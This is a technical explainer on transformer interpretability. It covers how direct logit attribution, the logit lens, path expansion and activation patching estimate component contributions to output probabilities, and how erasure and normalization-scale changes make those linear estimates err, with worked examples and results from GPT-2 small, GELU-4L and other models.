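# From component activations to output probabilities in transformers: why linear accounts mispredict, and by how much

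## What lies between a component's output and a token's probability?

A transformer language model takes a text, split into tokens (words or fragments of words), and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It does this through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that works on each position separately. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a trained network's behaviour through the operation of these parts, and much of their work is to determine what a given component (a head, an MLP layer or a single neuron) contributes to a given prediction.

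Each component of a transformer adds a vector to a running total, and the model computes its output from that total. One can use linear algebra to follow each vector to the output and estimate its contribution, but a few steps in the computation are not linear. How accurately these estimates predict each token's probability depends on those steps.

### The forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the model from text to probabilities. A step is linear if it turns a sum of inputs into the sum of the separate results, f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b). (The step may also add a fixed constant, which becomes one more term in the sum.) If every step were linear, one could pass each component's vector through separately and add the results at the end. At a nonlinear step, a vector's effect depends on which other vectors arrive with it.

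The pass begins by looking up each token's embedding, a learned vector. GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019, adds a second vector for the token's position. The smallest member of the family, GPT-2 small, is the standard test model in this literature. It has 12 layers of 12 heads, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and vectors of 768 numbers. The embedding starts the *residual stream*, a running sum at each token position that all later components read from and add their outputs to. The stream itself does no processing, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

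An attention head's output at position i is

$$h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

where x_j is the residual stream at position j, and W_V and W_O are learned matrices that stay the same for every input. The number A_ij is an attention weight, the share that position j has in what the head writes at position i. For each i the weights are positive and sum to 1, and the whole grid of them is the head's attention pattern. The head's output is thus pattern times values, and the values are linear in the residual stream. The pattern is not, because the head computes it from the same stream:

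$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\big((W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)\big)$$

An attention head computes the weight that position i gives to position j by applying softmax, a function explained below, to the dot products of the query W_Q x_i with the keys W_K x_j (up to a constant factor inside the softmax). A good match between query and key gives a large weight. The head then multiplies these weights by another function of the residual stream, so its output is not linear in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues get around this with a thought experiment in which they freeze the attention patterns, meaning that they run the model once, save all the patterns, and run it again with those patterns imposed. In a model that has only attention heads, and leaving normalization aside, the logits (the scores from which the probabilities are computed) are then a linear function of the input tokens.

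MLP layers allow no such trick. In the notation of Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, an MLP layer computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}x + b_{in}) + b_{out}$$

where σ is a fixed curve, usually the GeLU, which is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to the input itself for strongly positive ones. Each entry of the vector that σ produces is one neuron's activation. What the neuron writes is that activation times a fixed vector, a column of W_out, so the writing side is linear and only the reading side bends. In the last layer this helps a good deal. Nothing but the final normalization and a matrix stands between a last-layer neuron and the logits.

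Before each of these components reads the residual stream, the model normalizes it, and it does so once more at the very end.

### From the residual stream to probabilities

The model predicts the next token from the residual stream at the last position. After the last layer that stream is an exact sum,

$$x = e + \sum_{\ell}\Big(m_\ell + \sum_i h_{\ell,i}\Big)$$

with e the embedding, m_ℓ the output of the MLP in layer ℓ and h_ℓ,i the output of head i in that layer. In GPT-2 small the sum has 157 terms: one embedding, 144 heads and 12 MLP layers. In Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model that Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, it has 5,201.

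Next comes the final normalization. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which Ba, Kiros and Hinton introduced in *Layer Normalization* (2016):

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = g \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + b,\qquad \mu=\frac1d\sum_i x_i,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2}$$

Here d is the length of the vector, g and b are a learned gain and bias, ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, and σ is now a standard deviation and no longer the MLP's curve. The mean and standard deviation come from the one vector at hand, so every position in every text has its own. Chinchilla uses the simpler RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich proposed in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) as a cheaper substitute. It leaves out the mean:

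$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)},\qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x)=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_i x_i^2}$$

RMSNorm and LayerNorm give the same result when the mean of their inputs is zero. In Zhang and Sennrich's experiments, RMSNorm performed about as well as LayerNorm and cut running time by 7% to 64%, depending on the model.

For example, if the input is (4, 2, 0, −2), with gain 1 and bias 0, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 2.24, so LayerNorm gives (1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34). Its root mean square is 2.45, so RMSNorm gives (1.63, 0.82, 0, −0.82). Doubling the input to (8, 4, 0, −4) leaves both outputs unchanged, whereas a linear operation would double its output.

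However, the only nonlinear step is the division by σ, or by the root mean square. Subtracting the mean is linear, as Elhage and colleagues note, and the gain and bias are constants that one can merge into the matrix that follows. The divisor is a single number, the *normalization scale* s, which depends on all 157 terms.

The matrix that follows is the *unembedding*, W_U, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. It turns the normalized vector into one *logit* per token, the token's raw score. With the constants merged in (and the bias left out, since it adds the same fixed amount to a token's logit on every input), the logit of token t is

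$$z_t = \frac{1}{s}\,u_t\cdot x = \frac1s\Big(u_t\cdot e + \sum_{\ell} u_t\cdot m_\ell + \sum_{\ell,i} u_t\cdot h_{\ell,i}\Big)$$

where u_t is the token's row. Each term in the brackets belongs to one component, and reading the terms off with s held at its actual value is the method known as direct logit attribution.

Last, the *softmax* turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

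$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Suppose the vocabulary had only four tokens, A to D, with logits 5, 3, 2 and 0. The four exponentials sum to 176.9.

| Token | Logit | e to the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 148.4 | 0.839 |
| B | 3 | 20.1 | 0.114 |
| C | 2 | 7.4 | 0.042 |
| D | 0 | 1.0 | 0.006 |

Adding 10 to all four logits would leave the probabilities unchanged because the factor e¹⁰ cancels, so the probabilities depend only on differences between logits. The *logit difference* between two tokens is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For A and B it is 2, so A is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as B. But a single token's probability depends on every logit. Lowering only A's logit from 5 to 3 raises B's probability from 0.114 to 0.414, although no component's contribution to B's logit has changed. In GPT-2 small, the softmax denominator has 50,257 terms.

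For a run that has already happened, s is a known number, so each logit splits exactly among the components. It is harder to convert a component's share of a logit into a share of a probability. It is also harder to work out what the probabilities would have been if the component had written something else, since that could change s, the attention patterns of later heads and the activations of later neurons.

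### Two recurring cases

Two model behaviours recur in tests of such estimates. The first is induction, in which an attention head called an *induction head* finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. If a tokenizer splits the name Dursley into several pieces, such a head can complete the name the second time it appears. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in small attention-only models and worked out the mechanism, which takes two heads in different layers. A previous-token head in the earlier layer writes information at each position about the token just before it. The induction head builds its keys from that information, and its query matches keys that contain information about the current token. The best match is therefore the position right after the token's earlier occurrence. The head attends there and raises the logit of the token at that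 position.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defined induction heads by two behaviours, prefix matching and copying. The usual test is a sequence of random tokens repeated once, where ordinary language statistics don't help predict the next token. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) ran GPT-2 small on 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 again, and measured each head's attention from each repeated token to the token that had followed it the first time. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 (layer 5, head 5, and layer 6, head 9, counting from zero) were among the five highest scorers. Induction heads matter for more than repeated strings. According to *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), removing them harms a model's performance more when its prompt contains worked examples than when it does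 not.

The other case is *indirect object identification* (IOI), a task that Wang and colleagues also introduced. The model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. That difference corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, so if the two names were the only candidates, the correct one would have a probability of about 97%. The correct name's mean probability was in fact 49%. An average logit difference does not convert exactly into an average probability, but most of the gap arises because the other tokens in the vocabulary also receive probability. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model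 on IOI, probably because it requires the correct name to have a higher logit than every other token, not just the repeated name.

Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads in seven groups. Some heads detect that John occurs twice. These include two induction heads, which here signal the position of the repeated name rather than copy anything. S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) use that signal to steer a later group, the name mover heads, away from John. The name movers then attend to Mary and write a vector that raises Mary's logit.

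### Measuring what a component does

In *activation patching*, researchers measure a component's effect on the output by replacing its activation with the value it takes on another prompt and recording how the output changes. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), they run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save the output of one MLP layer. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that layer's output with the saved one and recompute everything after it. The resulting logits for "Paris" and "Rome" show how much the layer contributes to the landmark's effect on the output, and they usually fall between their values in the two ordinary runs. The comparison doesn't measure the effect of what the prompts share, such as being in English and stating a location.

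Patching can be done in two directions. *Denoising* copies an activation from a prompt that produces the behaviour into a run on one that does not, to test whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. *Noising* does the reverse, to test whether the component is necessary. Their results can differ when a behaviour needs two components together, because noising either one destroys the behaviour but denoising only one does not restore it. Ablation is a simpler method that overwrites an activation with zeros or with its average over many texts. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer patching, partly because it tends to keep the model closer to the activations it normally produces.

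Patching involves no approximation, since the model runs with the altered activation. The measured effect still depends on what the other components are doing during that run, a point that Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) develop in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. Patching is also slow because each component tested needs a fresh run, so attribution patching, a gradient-based estimate, is popular for large models.

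A component's *total effect* is the change that an ordinary patch produces when everything downstream is recomputed. The *direct effect* is the part that does not pass through later components. It is measured by taking the final residual stream, replacing what the component originally wrote with what it wrote on the other prompt, and recomputing only the final normalization, the unembedding and the softmax. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) defines the *indirect effect* as the total effect minus the direct effect. In the IOI task, the name movers act directly. The S-inhibition heads work mostly by changing where the name movers attend, so a measure of direct effects alone would largely miss them.

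A component's direct effect can be much smaller or much larger than its total effect. When Lieberum and colleagues patched components of Chinchilla on multiple-choice questions, head 18 of layer 24 had a large total effect that came almost entirely through later heads. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and the researchers had no satisfying explanation for this.

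Published direct effects are not always comparable, because researchers define "direct" differently. Wang and colleagues count a head's influence through later MLP layers as direct and exclude only paths through other attention heads. Stolfo and colleagues study neurons in the last layer, which have no later components, so their direct and total effects are the same under the definition above. But they use "direct" only for the part of the effect that remains when the normalization scale is held fixed, and they count the change in scale as a separate path to the output. Unless a study defines it otherwise, "direct effect" here means the effect when the scale is free to change.

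## What does direct logit attribution measure, and what does it leave out?

For a given prediction, direct logit attribution estimates how much the vector each component writes directly raises or lowers a chosen token's logit. It needs only one ordinary run of the model, so it can be applied to every head and neuron at once. It leaves out indirect effects. If a later component responds to what an earlier one wrote, the method counts the response as the later component's contribution.

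### One number per component

The logit of token t is u_t · x / s, where x is the final residual stream. Subtracting one token's logit from another's gives

$$z_A - z_B = \frac{1}{s}(u_A-u_B)\cdot x = \sum_c \frac{1}{s}(u_A-u_B)\cdot c$$

where c stands in turn for the embedding and for each component's output. The vector u_A − u_B is a fixed direction, the same for every prompt. A component's attribution is the dot product of its output with that direction, divided by the normalization scale.

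Researchers usually attribute the difference between two tokens' logits because, as *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) points out, only differences are meaningful. A head that raised every logit by 2 would score 2 for token A's logit but 0 for the difference between A's and B's logits.

In a toy example, the residual stream has two numbers, RMSNorm has a gain of 1, and the direction u_A − u_B is (1.5, 0.75).

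| Source | Vector written | Dot product with the direction | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 1) | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| Early head | (4, 0) | 6.00 | 2.00 |
| Late head | (−3.6, 3) | −3.15 | −1.05 |
| Sum | (1.4, 4) | 5.10 | 1.70 |

The root mean square of the summed vector is 3.0, so the logit difference is 5.10 / 3.0 = 1.70, and A is about 5.5 times as probable as B. The attributions also add up to 1.70, and their sum would equal the logit difference for any set of vectors.

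A head's output is itself a sum over source positions, so its attribution splits further:

$$\frac{1}{s}(u_A-u_B)\cdot h_i = \sum_j \frac{A_{ij}}{s}\,(u_A-u_B)\cdot W_O W_V x_j$$

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses a split of this kind to compare how much two parts of a prompt contribute to the next token. Its equations omit normalization, whereas *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) keeps the scale s at its value from the forward pass. Leaving out the division by s multiplies every score on a prompt by the same factor. This preserves the ranking of components on that prompt, but scores from different prompts can no longer be compared directly.

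An attribution is also exactly how much the logit difference would change if the component's vector were deleted from the final residual stream while s and every other vector stayed the same. It therefore compares the component with one that writes nothing. Activation patching, by contrast, gives zero for a head that writes the same vector on both prompts, however high its attribution.

### From the logit lens to the IOI circuit

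The method grew out of the *logit lens*, which the LessWrong user nostalgebraist published in 2020. The logit lens applies the final normalization and the unembedding to the residual stream after an intermediate layer, as if the model ended there. In GPT-2, the resulting predictions are often nonsense in the earliest layers, become plausible in later layers, and then converge on the final prediction.

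*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to produce plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Even where the lens seems to work, its output is hard to interpret because of "representational drift", or changes in how the model represents features from one layer to the next.

Elhage and colleagues applied the unembedding early, as the logit lens does, but to each component's output separately instead of to the whole residual stream. They argued that this is more natural because the residual stream is only a sum of those outputs. The logit lens at a given layer shows the total of the attributions up to that point, apart from the normalization scale, which differs from layer to layer.

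In the IOI study, Wang and colleagues used direct logit attribution to describe heads that they had already found by intervention. Patching each head's direct path to the logits sharply reduced the logit difference for heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, the name movers, and increased it for heads 10.7 and 11.10, the negative name movers. They then took the dot product of each head's output with the unembedding vectors of the two names and plotted it against the head's attention to each name. The more a name mover attended to a name, the larger its output was in that name's direction, with a correlation above 0.81 over 500 samples. The negative name movers' output pointed in the opposite direction.

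They left the final normalization out of these dot products, as they noted in a footnote. They wrote that approximations including it were complicated and gave similar correlations and plots.

One test of whether the name movers copy names in general needs no IOI prompt. It takes the residual stream at a name token after the first MLP layer, multiplies it by a head's output-value matrix (W_O W_V), and applies the final normalization and the unembedding. This simulates the head attending perfectly to that name. The name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time for all three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

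### Expanding a small model into paths

Direct logit attribution treats each component's output as given. For models without MLP layers, Elhage and colleagues traced every output back to the input tokens. They multiplied out the layers to write the logits as a sum of terms, one for each path from an input token to the output.

A transformer with no layers looks up a token's embedding and unembeds it. Its logits are W_U W_E t, where W_U is the unembedding matrix, W_E is the embedding matrix, and t is a vector with a 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary and 0 elsewhere. Such a model can learn only which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

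A single layer of attention heads adds one term for each head. Leaving normalization aside and writing W_OV for W_O W_V, the logits at position i are

$$z_i = W_U W_E\,t_i + \sum_h \sum_j A^h_{ij}\; W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j$$

The first term is the direct path from the current token. Each head's term represents information moved from an earlier token t_j, weighted by the attention pattern. The matrix W_U W_OV W_E gives that token's effect on every logit.

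This expansion predicts some of the model's errors. A head's attention weight depends on both the source token and the current token, but the effect of attending to a source token depends only on that token. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the weights of their one-layer models.

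In a two-layer model, the second layer's heads read a residual stream to which the first layer's heads have already written. Multiplying out gives

$$z_i = W_U W_E\,t_i + \sum_{h}\sum_j A^h_{ij}\, W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j + \sum_{h_1,h_2}\sum_k \big(A^{h_2}A^{h_1}\big)_{ik}\, W_U W^{h_2}_{OV} W^{h_1}_{OV} W_E\, t_k$$

where h runs over the heads of both layers, h₁ over the first layer's and h₂ over the second's. In the last sum, an earlier head moves information to a position and a later head moves it on from there. Elhage and colleagues call the pair a *virtual attention head* and this kind of dependence *V-composition*, because the earlier head's output enters through the later head's values.

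With 12 heads per layer, the two-layer model has 1 direct path, 24 paths through a single head and 144 through a pair, for a total of 169. The total grows by a factor of 13 with each layer, so GPT-2 small, with 12 layers, would have about 23 trillion paths even without its MLP layers. Direct logit attribution gives 25 numbers for the two-layer model. The number for a second-layer head combines the path through that head alone with the 12 paths that reach it through first-layer heads.

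The expansion is linear in the tokens only if the attention patterns and normalization scales are frozen. Each normalization layer on a path has its own scale, which Elhage and colleagues treat as a variable weight on every path through that layer.

The sum therefore gives the exact result of deleting or doubling a path when the model is rerun with the recorded attention patterns and scales. In an ordinary run, the patterns and scales would also respond to the change. For example, an induction head depends on its previous-token head through the keys, which help determine the attention pattern A. No term of the sum represents this dependence, because the sum treats A as fixed.

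Elhage and colleagues also measured how much the longer paths matter. They fixed a two-layer model's attention patterns to the recorded ones, allowed only paths up to a certain length, and compared the losses. Virtual heads made little difference to the loss, and most of the heads' contribution came from individual second-layer heads. They cautioned that virtual heads might matter much more in larger models.

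### Erasure in GELU-4L

Elhage and colleagues also suspected that some components free up space in the residual stream by reading vectors that are no longer needed and writing their negatives. Space may be scarce because, halfway through a 50-layer model, the preceding layers have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. They saw a hint of this "memory management" in some neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions.

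Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a four-layer model with eight heads per layer that the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda had trained on web text and Python code. They measured how much of a vector b is present in a vector a by the projection ratio

$$\mathrm{PR}(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2}$$

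The ratio is 1 if a contains b in full, 0 if it contains none of it, and negative if a points against b.

On 300 random samples of the training data, they followed the output of head 2 in layer 0 (L0H2). The ratio between the residual stream and this output was about 1 from the moment the head wrote it until the end of layer 1, and 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2 had written. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 consistently wrote in the direction opposite to L0H2's output, and the median ratio for their summed output was −0.907. A quarter of the values were below −1.128, so the six heads sometimes removed more than L0H2 had written.

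To test whether the six heads were responding to L0H2, Janiak and colleagues subtracted its output from their value inputs and changed nothing else. This raised the ratio after layer 2's attention heads from 0.12 to 0.91. They estimate that about 85% of the erasure in this layer depends on V-composition with L0H2. The ratio fell again after layer 2, so later components probably erase some of L0H2's output too.

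Their next experiment measured how erasure affects the attributions. At every position of 30 random samples, they computed L0H2's attribution for the logit difference between the model's two most probable next tokens. They did the same for the part of the six heads' output that depends on L0H2, which they isolated by subtracting what the heads write when L0H2's output is set to zero. The two sets of attributions had a correlation of −0.702 and a fitted slope of −0.613, so on average the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution. This is less than the 91% by which the heads shrank the vector itself, but the slope covers only the part of the vector that lies along the difference between two tokens, and only the erasure that runs through the values.

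Janiak and colleagues then constructed prompts on which direct logit attribution would be misleading. They chose four tokens whose unembedding vectors align with L0H2's output: "bottom", "State", "Church" and the double underscore that begins certain Python method names. For each token, they wrote a prompt that makes it the model's top prediction. On "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the logit for "bottom" is 1.07 higher than the logit for "top", and L0H2 has a substantial positive attribution for this difference. L0H2 also has a high attribution on the other three prompts.

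If L0H2 were using the prompt to choose "bottom", feeding it a different text should change its attribution. Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with its input from unrelated text of the same length, 300 times for each prompt, and its attribution stayed almost the same. In the same test, the attributions of the four other heads with the highest attributions for each prompt changed greatly.

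Janiak and colleagues conclude from this that L0H2 does not directly contribute to the four predictions. The replacement test alone does not show this, because a head that writes the same vector on every text could still raise the logit of "bottom" everywhere, as a constant bias would. The erasure is stronger evidence, since little of L0H2's vector is left in the stream after layer 2. They studied only one head in one small model. They recommend averaging attributions over prompts with different correct answers and checking them with activation patching.

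### Why the total is right and the causes are wrong

The toy example above contains the same mechanism. Suppose the late head attends only to the current position, copies the early head's vector scaled by −0.9, and derives the vector (0, 3) from the embedding. Its output is (−3.6, 0) + (0, 3) = (−3.6, 3), as in the table. With the scale held at 3.0, the logit difference of 1.70 is the sum of contributions from four paths.

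| Path to the output | Contribution | Component that receives the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding, directly | 0.75 | Embedding |
| Early head, directly | 2.00 | Early head |
| Early head, through the late head | −1.80 | Late head |
| Embedding, through the late head | 0.75 | Late head |

Direct logit attribution groups the paths by the last component on each path. This gives the early head 2.00 and the late head −1.05. But removing the early head and recomputing the late one eliminates both paths through the early head, and the logit difference falls by only 0.20, from 1.70 to 1.50, which is a tenth of the early head's attribution.

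The total is correct in both cases because moving the −1.80 from one component to another doesn't change the sum. Checking that the attributions add up to the logit difference is a good test for bugs in the code, but it can't show that a component with a large attribution is important. Treating nonlinearity better would not fix this, since every step in the example is linear once the scale is fixed.

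Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, expresses the general case in one line. If a is a head's output and R(a) is the result of the computation that follows it, then, leaving normalization aside,

$$\text{logits} = W_U\,a + W_U\,R(a)$$

Direct logit attribution is the first term, but the second term also depends on a. When later heads erase a, R(a) contains something close to −a.

Negative attributions are ambiguous for the same reason. In *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation*, layers 10 and 11 lowered the logit difference between the correct and incorrect answers, and the paper suggests that they might be introducing confusion. Layers that were removing vectors written earlier would produce the same negative attributions, so the attributions alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

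### Evidence from larger models

Large opposing contributions are also common in models other than GELU-4L. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) splits the logit of the predicted token among individual neurons and single channels of attention heads in 18 models. The contributions against the prediction added up to a median of seven times the net total. A claim such as "these components account for 90% of the prediction" therefore depends heavily on which total is used. In a 12-layer model that Oskin trained on the GPT-2 small architecture, 53 components reach 90% of the net total, but 23,971 are needed to reach 90% of the sum of absolute values.

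When Oskin removed the 4, 16 or 64 components with the highest attributions in that model, the token's logit fell by only 42% to 50% of the sum of those attributions, because the remaining components computed something different. A vector added before the second layer kept only about a tenth of its direction by the end of the model, while one added in the last third kept up to eight tenths. Direct attributions are therefore least reliable for early components such as L0H2. These results come from a single-author preprint, and the removal test covers only one model.

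Attributions may identify a useful group of components even when they misrank its members. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, looked for heads that retrieve a fact from a long text when the question shares no wording with it. They scored each head by its direct contribution to the answer token from the positions that contain the fact, minus its average contribution from an equally long stretch elsewhere. The subtraction cancels any contribution that does not depend on position, so it would remove much of the score of a head that writes the same vector whatever it attends to.

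In Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, ablating the 50 heads with the highest scores reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.401 to 0.000. Each head was ablated by replacing its queries with an average. Ablating 50 heads chosen by the best earlier method, which uses attention patterns, reduced the overlap only to 0.292. Ablating heads that contributed just as strongly to the answer's logit, but from irrelevant positions, did little harm. This suggests that a large direct contribution alone does not make a head important for the task.

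The method's ranking of individual heads agreed poorly with that from activation patching. The two methods shared only 2 of their top 10 heads in Qwen3-8B and 3 in Gemma-3-12B. Gema and colleagues therefore advise interpreting their top-scoring heads as collectively important. They also note that the method may favour late layers because it relies on the direct path, although the top 10 heads from activation patching were also in the upper layers.

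Another response is to pass the direct attributions backwards. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) starts with each component's direct contribution, divides that credit among the earlier components that supplied the relevant part of its output, and repeats this step until all the credit reaches the embeddings. Applied to GELU-4L, such a procedure should return much of the erasing heads' negative credit to L0H2, where it would offset the head's high score. The division becomes unstable when positive and negative terms nearly cancel, because the denominator is then close to zero. The method prevents this by setting a minimum for the denominator, so the total credit is no longer exactly conserved.

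## How large is the error from holding the final normalization fixed?

Direct logit attribution holds the normalization scale at its value from the ordinary run. But removing a component's vector from the final residual stream changes the scale, which changes every token's logit. An attribution can therefore be wrong even for a component followed only by the final normalization.

### The formula for the error

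Let x be the final residual stream, c the output of one component, s the scale of x, and s′ the scale of x − c. As before, u_t includes the mean subtraction and the gain. The logit of token t with and without c is

$$z_t=\frac{u_t\cdot x}{s},\qquad z'_t=\frac{u_t\cdot (x-c)}{s'}$$

The exact direct effect of c is z_t − z′_t. The attribution is u_t · c / s, which one can rewrite as

$$\frac{u_t\cdot c}{s}=\frac{u_t\cdot x}{s}-\frac{u_t\cdot(x-c)}{s}=z_t-\rho\,z'_t,\qquad \rho=\frac{s'}{s}$$

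Subtracting this from the exact effect gives

$$\text{exact effect}-\text{attribution}=(\rho-1)\,z'_t$$

The error is the logit that remains after removing c, multiplied by the proportional change in the scale. If removing c lowers the scale by 5% and leaves the token with a logit of 10, the exact effect is 0.5 below the attribution. For a logit difference, the same formula applies with the remaining difference in place of the remaining logit. The formula also covers patching, which replaces c with the vector that the component wrote on another prompt. Here z′ and ρ refer to the stream after the replacement, and the attribution is computed for the change in c.

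The toy residual stream of an embedding and two heads, with its logit difference of 1.70, gives these values when one subtracts each vector in turn and leaves the other two as they are:

| Vector removed | Attribution | Scale ratio ρ | Logit difference left | Exact direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding (1, 1) | 0.75 | 0.71 | 1.33 | 0.37 |
| Early head (4, 0) | 2.00 | 1.13 | −0.27 | 1.97 |
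| Late head (−3.6, 3) | −1.05 | 1.20 | 2.29 | −0.59 |

Removing the early head changes the scale by 13%, yet its attribution is nearly right, because very little logit difference remains for the new scale to act on. The late head's attribution is off by 0.46. The exact effects add up to 1.75 and not to 1.70, so they no longer split the logit difference among the components. (Each vector here is as large as a sizeable part of the stream, so the errors are bigger than a typical component would cause.)

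The error does not depend on how much c wrote towards token t, so a component can change the logit of a token it never wrote to. Suppose c is perpendicular to u_t, so its attribution for t is zero, and removing it lowers the scale by 5%. A logit of 12 then rises to 12 / 0.95 = 12.6. Some last-layer neurons affect the output almost entirely by changing the scale.

The opposite mistake occurs when c points along the stream. If c is a tenth of x, its attribution is a tenth of the logit. Removing c leaves a shorter vector with the same direction, which normalization scales back to the original length. The logit doesn't change, so the direct effect is zero.

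### The case for holding the scale fixed

The scale is an average over many dimensions, 768 in GPT-2 small, and 157 terms contribute to it. One component should therefore move it only slightly. How much depends on the component's length and direction. If a is the length of c divided by the length of the rest of the stream, and φ is the angle between the two, then

$$\frac{1}{\rho^2}=1+2a\cos\varphi+a^2$$

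Two unrelated directions in 768 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Removing a component that is perpendicular to the rest of the stream and a tenth as long lowers the scale by only 0.5%. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.5 instead, removing the component lowers the scale by 5%. So the argument for holding the scale fixed depends mostly on the assumption that components write in unrelated directions.

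Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a reason to doubt this. When a head strongly predicts the correct next token, other components are probably predicting it too, so their outputs point partly in the same direction. In Pythia-160M, a small open language model, they examined the 2% of tokens on which one last-layer head had its largest direct effect. Replacing the head's output lowered the scale on 91% of these tokens when the replacement was its output on unrelated text, on 99% when it was its average output, and on all of them when it was zeros. For another last-layer head, replacing the output with zeros reduced the norm of the residual stream by about 5%.

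Small changes of scale matter because they multiply the whole remaining logit. In Rushing and Nanda's example, a 2% change shifts the difference between two tokens' logits by 0.2 when they are 10 apart. For comparison, they regard a head's direct effect as significant from about 1 upwards.

The error can reverse the sign of an effect. Pythia-160M runs the attention heads and MLP of each layer in parallel, so the final normalization is the only nonlinearity between a last-layer head and the logits. Rushing and Nanda zeroed one of these heads and found tokens whose logit rose even though the head's attribution was positive. By the formula, this happens whenever (1 − ρ)z′ is larger than the attribution. With a remaining logit of 10 and a 5% fall in the scale, any positive attribution below 0.5 has the wrong sign.

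Rushing and Nanda estimate that the final normalization scale accounts for around 30% of self-repair (the recovery of a logit after a head is removed). They average over the tokens where each head has the largest direct effect and limit each token's share to between 0 and 100%. They treat the figure as directional, and elsewhere they describe it as a share of the head's direct effect instead.

Wendler leaves normalization out of the derivation of direct logit attribution on the grounds that a first-order approximation of it is good. But a first-order approximation is not the same as a fixed scale. The gradient of a logit takes into account how c changes the scale, which leads to the estimate

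$$\frac{u_t\cdot c}{s}-z_t\,\frac{x\cdot c}{\lVert x\rVert^2}$$

for RMSNorm, and the same with means subtracted for LayerNorm. The second term is missing from direct logit attribution. For a small c, the gradient estimate is the more accurate of the two, and it correctly gives zero to a component that points along the stream.

However, the gradient estimates of all the components add up to zero. With a final normalization, rescaling the whole stream doesn't change the logits, so the gradient has no component along the stream, as Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) prove in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*. Attributions that hold the normalization fixed add up to the logit only because they ignore the components' effect on the scale.

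### The error in GPT-2 small

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error in GPT-2 small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens from The Pile, a large text dataset. They excluded sequences containing tokens absent from their fine-tuning data. For each attention head, they computed the attribution for the logit of the correct next token and the exact direct effect of removing the head. They then divided the average size of the difference between the two by the average size of the direct effect.

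The error from holding the final normalization fixed was 49.07% (95% confidence interval 29.92% to 66.10%). In a control model, which Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned with its normalization layers in place, it was 57.85% (38.52% to 74.52%). In a version of GPT-2 small without normalization layers, the error was necessarily 0%, because there is no nonlinear step between the final stream and the logits.

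Small changes in the scale can produce an error of this size, because most heads write very little in the direction of any one token, while the error grows with the token's whole logit. If a head's attribution is 0.1 and the remaining logit is 10, a scale change of 0.5% produces an error of 0.05, which is half the attribution.

The measurement uses a single token's logit, which includes any shift shared by all tokens, although such shifts do not affect the probabilities. Suppose that removing a head leaves tokens A and B with logits of 32 and 30 and lowers the scale by 2%. Holding the scale fixed then gives errors of −0.64 for A and −0.60 for B, but only −0.04 for the difference between them. If the logits were 2 and 0, the relative probabilities of the two tokens and the error in the difference would be the same, but the single-logit errors would be −0.04 and 0.

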